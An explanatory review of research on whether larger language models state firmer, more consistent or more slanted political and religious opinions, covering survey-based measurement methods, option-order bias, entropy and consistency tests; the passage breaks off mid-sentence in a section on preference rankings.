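# Do larger language models hold stronger political and religious opinions?

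## What it means for a language model to state an opinion

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people ask them about taxes, abortion or God, they sometimes take a position and sometimes politely decline to. Researchers study these replies with opinion polls, values surveys and political questionnaires designed for people. Several report that larger models give stronger opinions than smaller ones. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave popular chat models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters to parties, and found a tilt towards left-leaning parties that was most marked in the larger models. The meaning of such a result depends on what a model does when it answers a survey question.

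### Prediction, size and training

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. The same procedure produces a reply about capital punishment and a reply about the boiling point of water, and no step in it retrieves an opinion as such.

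The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models ranging from 350 million parameters (350M) to 178 billion (178B) in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Larger models have often also seen more text and had more work put into their later training, so differences between small and large models may not come from size alone.

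Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum discussions, and the result is a base model. In post-training, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. Human raters or another model judge the replies. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses as chat assistants.

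### Why a base model has no single speaker

Pretraining text has a vast number of authors, and a good predictor must be able to continue text by any of them. Marks and colleagues give the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has some model of Obama. Similarly, a base model will continue a sermon as a sermon and an atheist pamphlet as an atheist pamphlet. A bare survey question about God contains few clues about who is answering, so the model's probabilities blend the answers of all the kinds of people who could plausibly have written the next line.

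Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the answering side picks an object and sticks to it, but a dialogue program built on a language model only generates each reply to fit the earlier ones, without picking an object. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the program names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the program may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". Similarly, when a base model agrees with a survey item on one run, that answer doesn't reflect a fixed opinion, and the next run may produce a different character's answer.

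Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that post-training gives a model default positions, which makes it meaningful, at least in principle, to ask what opinions an instruction-tuned model reflects. In their tests, such models answered less consistently than a single stable character would, but more consistently than a crowd. The assistant character also comes partly from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified the internal direction that marks this character in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and steered the corresponding base models along it. The base models then tended to complete sentences about themselves as helpful types of people would, and they mentioned spiritual or religious purposes significantly less often. Choosing a helpful character may therefore also change a model's religious tone, even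 if nobody trained for that change.

Santurkar and colleagues speak of model "opinions" for brevity, but they deny that models have opinions of their own. In their view, a model's answers reflect the people who helped make it. A model's "stated opinion" is the answer it gives to a question of opinion, or the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The term likewise implies nothing about whether the model believes what it states.

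### One question, three readings

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social one. It has 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but there is no neutral option.

A researcher can get an answer from a model by listing four options labelled A to D after the proposition, ending the prompt with "Answer:", and measuring the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the model gives 0.12 to A, 0.24 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.01 to D. The researcher divides each probability by their sum, 0.40, and reports 30% strongly disagree, 60% disagree, 7.5% agree and 2.5% strongly agree. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that base models follow instructions so poorly that their free completions are hard to interpret,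 so researchers have little alternative to this method with those models. The method also measures firmness directly, distinguishing a model that gives an option a probability of 0.98 from one that gives it 0.51.

This method discards the probability on all other openings, however. In the invented case that was 60%, perhaps including the beginning of "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the top-scoring letter with the full written reply in six instruction-tuned models, using questions from American opinion polls. For Llama 2 Chat, the two disagreed in 66.2% of cases at 7B and 13.3% at 70B. Refusals explain part of the gap, since the 7B model refused about half the time and the 70B model less than a tenth of the time. Because the letters match the replies better as models grow, a trend in letter probabilities across sizes may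 partly be a trend in how well the letters represent the reply. Letter probabilities also have other distortions, including A-bias, a tendency to pick the option labelled "A" whatever it says. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that A-bias confounds normalised entropy, a common measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers.

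A researcher can instead instruct the model to pick one option, repeat the request many times and count the results. This works even when a company does not release probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports probabilities over a five-point scale where they were available and ten repeated samples where they were not. Ten samples are few for judging firmness, because a model that gives one option a probability of 0.95 will pick it all ten times in about 60% of trials. In those trials, it looks the same as a model that gives the option a probability of 0.999. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends dozens of samples.

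Taking only a model's most probable reply, instead of sampling repeatedly, can greatly change the result. Libovický had a 7B instruction-tuned Mistral model reason before answering and measured how far its answers were from the American average, as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.022 with repeated sampling and 0.188 when the most probable token was taken at every step. By the same measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. Depending on how its answers were chosen, the same model was either about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or further from them than any two of the countries compared are from each other.

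Forcing a model to choose also has a drawback, because a forced answer shows which side the model picks when it can't stay neutral but cannot record neutrality itself. Röttger and colleagues first gave the 62 propositions to ten instruction-tuned models without requiring them to choose an option. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant did so for 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of the invalid replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then pressed the models harder to choose, eventually warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers, while the GPT-3.5 versions gave them at least 80.6% of the time. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that used this test on language models had forced a choice.

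In the remaining method, researchers ask the model for free text, such as a blog post about the proposition, and a person or a second model labels the result as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. This is the closest method to what ordinary users do. The labelling can be accurate, as the classifier that Röttger and colleagues used matched human labels in at least 99% of cases. But the labels don't record strength, so a passionate essay and a lukewarm one both count as "agree". The format also affected which side the models took. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and a 7B Mistral model did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way, which looks more like an effect of the format than like 62 separate opinions. Röttger and colleagues favour free text because it is more realistic, but they advise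 limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

How researchers read a model's answer can determine whether a trend with size appears. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had instruction-tuned and reasoning models of 1B to 70B answer political questions in the role of particular American and German respondents. They showed the options as full text or as letters, in the original order or reversed, and scored how well the answers agreed across these layouts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models could output only valid options, agreement rose from 0.18 for models of 1–3B to 0.49 at 7–8B and 0.74 at 32–70B. When the researchers read the answers from first-token probabilities instead, agreement showed no overall rise with size, at 0.34, 0.23 and 0.27. The models were playing assigned characters, so these scores do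 not describe their default opinions.

### Four claims in one

The statement that larger models hold stronger opinions runs together four claims about what happens as size increases:

- Models answer more firmly, with their probability further from an even split once the order and labels of the options have been averaged out.
- Models answer more consistently, keeping the same stance across rewordings, negations and related questions.
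- Models show a clearer lean, so that their answers add up to a recognisable direction on a scale such as left to right.
- Models answer more like certain groups of people, for example liberals or graduates.

A model's opinions can be firm, consistent or slanted to one side without having the other two properties. A model might assign a probability of 99% to "agree" for both "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich should pay more tax", which is firm but inconsistent. Another might give 60% to the same side under every wording, which is consistent but not very firm. A model with firm, consistent answers that are left-wing on economics and conservative on religion would land near the middle of a single left–right scale and show no lean.

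Real models come apart in similar ways. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option. Of five ideological groups in the American polls its answers came closest to those of liberals, yet on religion it sided with conservatives. Nor did its lean make it a good likeness of liberals. On a scale where 1 means identical spreads of answers, it scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative. The base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals, although its best match was with moderates. So the tuned model tilted further towards liberals and resembled them less, because real liberals disagree with one another and the model's answers hardly varied. (The contrast here is between kinds of training, and says nothing about size.)

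A model's average answers can also resemble a group's without the links between answers that people show. For example, people who want a stronger role for religion in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such links in models and in national populations. The Mistral setup that came closest to the American average had a pattern of links that differed from the American one by 1.62 on his measure, while human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also more strongly linked to one another than people's are.

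### Why the answers matter

One reason to care about language models' opinions is their possible effect on elections. Exler and colleagues worry that models many people consult for information could sway voters, and that users can't catch a slant by checking facts, the way they can catch an invented fact. Opinions also matter for predicting what more capable systems will value. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals. Some philosophers have argued for a similar view. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites Peter Railton's hypothesis that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations develop together, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's argument that a system superior to humans in every kind of reasoning should also be able to see that a goal is not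 worth pursuing. If they are right, values might improve as models grow, and answers to contested questions are one place to look for signs of improvement.

The opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012), which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis is compatible with a very intelligent agent being good at moral reasoning.

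Dung uses that last point to reply to Railton, Müller and Cannon, arguing that a system could give excellent answers about what one ought to do, and write good ethics papers, without any motive to act on them. Survey answers reflect judgement rather than motivation, so they are weak evidence about goals. They also cannot refute a thesis about which combinations of capability and goals are possible. They are more relevant to the weaker claim that greater capability is likely to produce good values, but testing it requires a standard for which values are better, and a question about taxing the rich does not supply one.

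## How firmly models answer, and how option order distorts the measure

Of the four claims about larger models, the one that they answer more firmly is the easiest to write as a formula, but it is also easy to measure wrongly. Measuring this firmness, or strength, properly requires averaging over different orders and labels for the options. Many studies skip this step, and the omission can change which of two models looks more opinionated.

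### Normalised entropy

For a question with n options, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, write normalised entropy as

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the options. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. Dividing by log₂ n puts questions with two options and questions with five on the same scale. The lower the entropy, the stronger the stated opinion.

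The scale is far from linear. On a two-option question, a 0.7 to 0.3 split has an entropy of 0.88, and a 0.9 to 0.1 split has an entropy of 0.47. A model can therefore have a clear preference and still score fairly close to 1.

The formula also ignores what the options mean. A model that divides its probability equally between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a four-point scale has an entropy of 0.5, the same as a model that divides it equally between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", although only the second model's answers fall on both sides of the question.

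### Extreme answers and mixed ones

Strength is different from extremity, which is how far a position lies from the middle of the range of opinion. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to keeping the army at its present size holds a firm but moderate opinion. A model that gave 0.4 to abolishing the army and spread the rest over smaller cuts would have a weak preference for an extreme position.

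A moderate average can hide extreme answers in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a large American election survey to 31 models and compared the answers with those of 60,000 voters. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a voter and to reply with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". They then scored models on each issue against the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative on gun control and policing. Most of the other models scored this way also combined extreme positions, though GPT-4o stayed close to strong Democrats on nearly everything. According to political science research that Aldahoul and colleagues cite,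 most moderate American voters also hold strong views that average out to a moderate position.

To measure how mixed a model's answers were, the researchers coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then took the variance. The median voter scored about 0.8 and strong partisans averaged 0.6. The typical model was close to the strong partisans, and larger models tended to score lower. But when answers can take only two values, the variance is 4q(1 − q), which depends only on q, the share of conservative answers. A model that chose every answer at random would score about 1, and so would a model with strong convictions split evenly between the parties. One-word replies don't distinguish these cases either, because a model that gives "Support" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both reply "Support".

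The issue scores are better evidence of opposed opinions, since a model answering at random would rarely be conservative on nearly every gun question and liberal on nearly every abortion question. However, each issue has only four to eight questions, and the most striking example, Mistral Nemo, is now doubtful. A later version of the study, with 43 models, leaves it and three others out of an issue-by-issue table because of excessive refusals, instability or response-order bias.

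That later version also examines free-text replies, where there is no list of options to bias the model. The researchers took political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three more models then judged whether each reply was liberal, conservative or neutral. Among the 883 conversations that all three could judge, the liberal share of replies exceeded the conservative share by 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT replies and by 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast. But 80.8% of the ChatGPT replies were judged neutral, compared with 66.2% of Grok's. Grok gave more liberal replies and about twice as many conservative ones. The judges agreed only modestly, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the two models clearly differed in how often they took a side, despite having almost the same average lean.

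### How option order can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, two models answer one question with the options "agree" and "disagree". The small model gives option A a probability of 0.9, whether A is "agree" or "disagree". The large model gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 when it is option A and 0.6 when it is option B.

| | "Agree" as A | "Agree" as B | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
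| Small model, probability of "agree" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Small model, entropy | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Large model, probability of "agree" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Large model, entropy | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A researcher who used only the original order would report entropies of 0.47 for the small model and 0.72 for the large one, and conclude that the small model was more opinionated. Averaging the probabilities over both orders gives what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the adjusted response. The small model's adjusted response is an even split, because it never had a preference between agreeing and disagreeing. The large model still favours "agree", so the ranking reverses. The averaging has to come before the entropy calculation, because averaging the two entropies instead would leave the small model's score at 0.47, and it would still appear opinionated.

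The same procedure measures A-bias, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define as P(A) − 1/k. Here P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all orders, and k is the number of options. The small model has an A-bias of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The large model gives A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so its A-bias is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Low entropy in a single option order is a poor sign of conviction in real models too. People who are confident of an opinion are less easily swayed by the form of a question. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine models by changing survey questions in ways known to affect people's answers, including reversing the options. The entropy of the original answers had no relation to how much the answers changed in seven of the models, and only a weak one in the other two, Llama 2 70B and a version of GPT-3.5.

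Option bias can also make a model appear to hold a political position when its answers reflect no opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model always choosing the first option on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score about 0.0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, well into the authoritarian half. The social scale has more than twice as many items, so the bias accumulates there.

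### Forty-three models and a census questionnaire

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how entropy changes with model size. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire covering topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. They tested 43 base and instruction-tuned models, ranging from 110M to 175B parameters, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter. They then repeated each question with the answers in every possible order, up to a limit of 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options. For OpenAI's models, the limit was 50 because OpenAI charged for each query.

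With the options in their original order, the entropy of the base models' answers rose by a roughly similar amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger base models therefore spread their answers more evenly, the opposite of what one would expect if opinions grew stronger with scale. The content of the question hardly affected the entropy. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while the great majority answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, yet a given model had much the same entropy on both questions.

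A-bias explains this pattern. Every model had substantial A-bias, and in models with a few billion parameters or fewer it was often so strong that they answered "A" to nearly every question. Such models have low entropy for the same reason as the small model in the table. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that swapping the order of the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's apparent population from mostly male to mostly female.

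The letter A always came first in these tests, so an apparent preference for it could have been a preference for the first position. In a further experiment on several families of base models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions independently. They found both biases, but letter bias was more common and persisted at every model size, while position bias fell more clearly as models grew. They suspected that models favour "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common first word, and small models switched to favouring "I". Labels such as R, S and N, which have more similar frequencies, reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias. Averaging over orders is therefore still necessary, because it gives every answer each letter and each position equally often.

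After this averaging, the trend with size disappeared. The base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, whether they had 110 million parameters or 175 billion. By this measure, a larger base model has no firmer answers than a smaller one, and neither has much of an answer at all. (Near-even answers also make a model resemble whichever social groups are most evenly divided, which matters for studies of whose views models reflect.)

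The instruction-tuned models' adjusted entropy varied much more from question to question than the base models' did, so their answers did depend on the question's content. They still generally had higher entropy than the census population, and their A-bias was about as strong as that of the base models. Their answers also did not become reliably more like people's answers. Even GPT-4, the closest match to the census, was closer to the real population than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not report that adjusted entropy falls with size among the tuned models, so their results do not directly support the claim that larger chat models answer more firmly.

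In an exploratory test on the election survey, Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar gap between base and tuned models. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the conservative answer on 46% of the questions, close to the 50% expected from random choice, and the tuned version did so on 20%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 26% in the base version and 17% in the tuned version. The larger base model split its answers less evenly, but the two models come from different companies, and two are too few to show a trend.

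Census questions are an odd test of opinion because they ask for facts about a respondent, and the prompt doesn't describe one. An assistant has no sex or commute to report, so an even split may be a reasonable response. A model that splits evenly between "male" and "female" could still answer firmly about abortion. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their entropy analysis on about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and 2,300 from international surveys, so the near-even answers of base models are not peculiar to the census. They left OpenAI's models out of this extension because of the cost, so it does not cover text-davinci-003, the tuned model that Santurkar and colleagues found putting more than 0.99 of its probability on one option.

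Another limit is that the measure uses letter probabilities, which often don't match what a small tuned model writes when it can reply in full. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of option order in small models, notes that *Look at the Text* also found that when the letter and the written answer disagree, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered. The adjusted entropy of a tuned model's letters may therefore understate how settled its written answers are.

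Averaging can also hide a real preference when label bias is strong. Suppose a hypothetical model would favour "agree" by odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, if labels had no effect, but the letter A multiplies the odds of any answer by 50. The model then gives "agree" a probability of 0.995 as option A and 0.07 as option B. The average is 0.53, with an entropy above 0.99, so the preference barely shows in the measure. This could be happening in small models, where the bias toward A is strongest. It can't explain the high entropy of the larger base models, which was often near 1 before any averaging. But adjusted strength could still rise with model size simply because label bias falls, even if the underlying preferences stay the same.

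### Option bias in newer models

Working with log-probabilities avoids the burying problem, at least when a label multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In the invented case, averaging the log-odds over the two orders cancels the factor of 50 and recovers the odds of 4 to 1. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) use a correction of this kind in *RBCorr*. They take about 100 questions on which each label is the right answer equally often, average the log-probability a model gives each label, and subtract that average from the label's log-probability on all the remaining questions.

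Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with a smaller and a larger size in each family and a base and a tuned version of each size. The questions had right answers and covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, general knowledge and logical entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They measured bias as the distance between the model's share of answers on each label and an even split. Larger models usually had less bias than smaller ones in the same family, and tuned versions usually had less than base versions. One exception was on the entailment questions, where the 27B Gemma 3 base model, one of the larger models tested, had the strongest preference for a single label.

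The biases could be large enough to hide a model's ability to answer correctly. On yes-or-no reading questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 0.41 and an accuracy of 59%, and the correction raised its accuracy to about 88%. Before correction, the tuned version had a bias of 0.13 and an accuracy of 87%.

Less bias on questions with right answers may not mean less bias on questions of opinion. A model that has learned that 17 plus 15 is 32 can choose that answer despite a bias toward another option's label, but whether taxes are too high has no right answer to counter the bias. *Bits or permutations?* cites a test of four commercial models by Tamba, in which position bias was detectable only on tasks where a model scored between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that the bias could seldom affect their answers. The difference between the two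 kinds of question may also explain why Bhatt and Ivanova found less bias in tuned models while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose questions had no right answers, found about the same amount.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their political questions with the options shuffled. They measured agreement between repetitions with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama 3.2 1B looked reliable when the order stayed the same, with a kappa of 0.88, but its kappa fell to −0.01 when the order changed, so its answers to the 2022 survey had depended on the position of the options. With shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.88 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.90, so nearly all the improvement came between 1B and 8B. In the Gemma family, the 9B model scored 0.97 and the 27B model 0.88. A study that compares sizes from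 1B upwards using a single option order may therefore find a spurious trend because of its smallest model.

Order effects persist in models above 1B parameters. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found them on American opinion-poll questions in all three models it tested, a 7B Mistral, an 8B Llama and a 12B Gemma. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had a tuned model of about 3.5B parameters answer survey questions as members of various social groups. Reversing the answer scales moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This model favoured options near the end of the list, so not all small models prefer the first option. The bias also does not always fall steadily with size. Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the options of 271 opinion-poll questions and found no consistent trend across the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama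 2, whether base or tuned.

Option order has a much smaller effect in some recent models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked six of them for verdicts with the options in both orders. Listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points, and the letter attached to a verdict had no effect. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same verdict in all 33 samples. This firmness survives a change of order, but the study did not compare models by size.

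Even when a model's average bias is low, its answers in a single order can be unreliable. *Bits or permutations?* shows that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices is the flip rate (the share of questions whose answer changes with the order) multiplied by how far the letters chosen on those questions favour some positions over others. On two-option questions, for example, a model could change its answer on 40% of questions, picking whichever option comes first on half of them and whichever comes second on the other half. Its A-bias would be zero, but its answers to those questions in any single order would be unreliable.

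Researchers also can't measure the bias once and reuse the correction. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only about 10% of corrections met this standard when applied to another model in the same family or to another prompt format, and 22% did when applied to another set of questions. For models available only through an online interface that doesn't provide probabilities, *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy. Telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias, and neither does having it reason before it answers.

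## Whether larger models keep the same opinion when the question changes

A model that favours the same answer however the options are ordered may still change sides when a researcher rewords the question. Keeping one stance across wordings is the simplest kind of consistency. A model can also be consistent across issues, if its positions on welfare, policing and the environment fit a familiar ideology. The third kind is consistency in choices between pairs of outcomes, which means the choices fit a single ranking and the model never picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

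### Rewording, negating and reversing a statement

In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that trivial changes of wording could change a model's answers. They put the Political Compass propositions to GPT-3.5 and a 7B Mistral model under ten versions of the opening question, asking for the model's "view", for example, instead of its "opinion". Depending on the version, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test, but each one's position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map.

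Free-text answers were only slightly more consistent, with GPT-3.5 contradicting itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. They were also further right on economic questions and more libertarian on social ones, with at least two-thirds of the changes on each going in that direction. The models' majority answers only ever switched from agreeing to disagreeing, so this shift may depend on which side the test's propositions are worded to favor. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough post-training would make future models more consistent.

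Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested whether model size makes a difference. They took 239 statements from questionnaires that match voters to parties in seven European countries. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers wrote a negation, which adds a word such as "not", and a reversal, which changes the main verb or adjective to give the opposite meaning. The researchers tested Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, a 7B Mistral, the 11B Flan-T5, and GPT-3.5, which they took to have 20 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned, because the base models they tried gave no reliable answers.

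The researchers gave each model six different instructions, with the answer labels in both orders, and collected 30 replies to each prompt. They counted a stance as significant only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive replies excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. Llama 2 70B took a significant stance on more than 80% of the statements, while Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 did so on about 40%.

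The negations and reversals matter because a model that agreed with every statement would pass the paraphrase test. On a sample of 50 statements, Ceron and colleagues compared the models with six students who answered according to their own politics. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of answers, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and well below 0 on negations and reversals.

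| | Paraphrase | Negation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The largest Llama model matched the students on paraphrases but scored only about half as high as they did on the other two tests, and on negation it did no better than the 13B version. Six students are a rough benchmark, and their own scores were far from perfect. Still, size helped most on paraphrases, a test that a model could pass just by tending to agree. Larger Llama 2 models were also more consistent across instructions, with the share of statements on which a model took the same side under all six instructions rising from 35.9% at 7B to 51.8% at 13B and 74.8% at 70B.

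Later studies have had mixed results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested whether models voted the same way on parliamentary motions when the prompt was reworded. Smaller models occasionally changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable. In earlier tests, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 37% of Röttger and colleagues' propositions and about 17% of Ceron and colleagues' statements. Part of the gap between those two figures may arise because Röttger and colleagues used ten rewordings and Ceron and colleagues used six, which left fewer chances for a contradiction. Results may also differ because motions and policy proposals are more concrete than many propositions on the Political Compass, such as "all authority should be questioned".

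Models in other recent tests still changed their answers when the prompt changed. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), five models changed their stance on at least one topic when the researchers paraphrased the question. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that the wording of the instruction and the language of the prompt shifted the Political Compass position of all seven of its models with more than 1B parameters.

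In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested models in a more realistic setting and found that larger models were not more consistent across formats, except among the DeepSeek models. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked nine models for their stance in five multiple-choice formats. The models also wrote a reply to each post and a comment on it, which a judge model labelled. When a model's answers differed between formats, it had often taken a weak stance in one of them rather than switched from support to opposition. Some of the inconsistency may also come from errors by the judge, which labelled 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments correctly in a human check.

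These tests all try to keep the question's meaning fixed. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) instead added political signals, either by using a term one side favours or by building an assumption into the question. All seven models in its main analysis moved towards the position the assumption implied, in both multiple-choice and free-text answers. Loaded terms also shifted the answers, and in some models and formats changed which side the model took. People respond to framing too, so this is a milder fault than changing sides depending on whether the question says "thoughts" or "view". But users often phrase political questions in their own side's terms, and a model that answers neutral paraphrases consistently may still give them different answers.

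### Positions that usually go together

Ceron and colleagues say a model has a political bias if it has a reliable preference on some policy, and a political worldview if its preferences also fit together. To look for a worldview, they kept only the statements on which a model had passed every test of wording, order and sampling, then scored its support for eight policy positions from −1 to 1.

The 7B models passed the tests on too few statements to get a score in most areas. The larger models strongly supported a liberal society and an expanded welfare state. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 clearly favoured more environmental protection, and the two larger Llama models did so moderately. But GPT-3.5 and those Llama models also favoured law and order, which covers measures on discipline and public safety that right-wing parties usually promote. The larger models also moderately supported free-market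 economics and restraint in public finances. They took no clear position on restricting migration, and only Flan-T5 supported an open foreign policy.

Overall, the models' answers still matched those of left-wing parties best. Left-wing and centrist parties agree with more of the statements than right-wing parties do, so a model that agreed with everything would have looked left-wing. Ceron and colleagues therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models still matched the left in both. They concluded that only models with at least 20 billion parameters could reliably be called left-leaning, and that even those lacked a consistent worldview.

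Calling this mixture inconsistent means judging it against European party programmes. Supporting both generous welfare and strict policing is not contradictory, unlike agreeing with both a statement and its negation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study that compared models with American voters, cites research in which fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. It adds that people have reasons to make their views cohere, such as party loyalty, reputation and discomfort with contradiction, while a model's coherence is a by-product of its training. A larger model can therefore answer each question more dependably without becoming more uniform in its politics.

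The mixture may also have been specific to the models of that time. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined the same eight policy areas in newer models, including several training stages of OLMo 3. All but one model showed very weak support for law and order. The models generally opposed free-market economics, restraint in public finances and restrictions on migration, and favoured an open foreign policy. Their answers fit a left-wing programme better than those of Ceron and colleagues' models did. The two studies used different model families, so the change could come from the training data or methods and is not evidence of an effect of size.

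### Choices between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for a more abstract kind of consistency: whether a model's choices fit a single ranking of possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and included political ones such as a national carbon tax.

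The prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B and asks which the model would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and pooled the replies to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. After a random first batch, a program repeatedly selected pairs whose ranking still looked uncertain, asked the model about those, and updated its estimates.

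The estimates come from a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which each outcome has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. The probability of picking x over y is then

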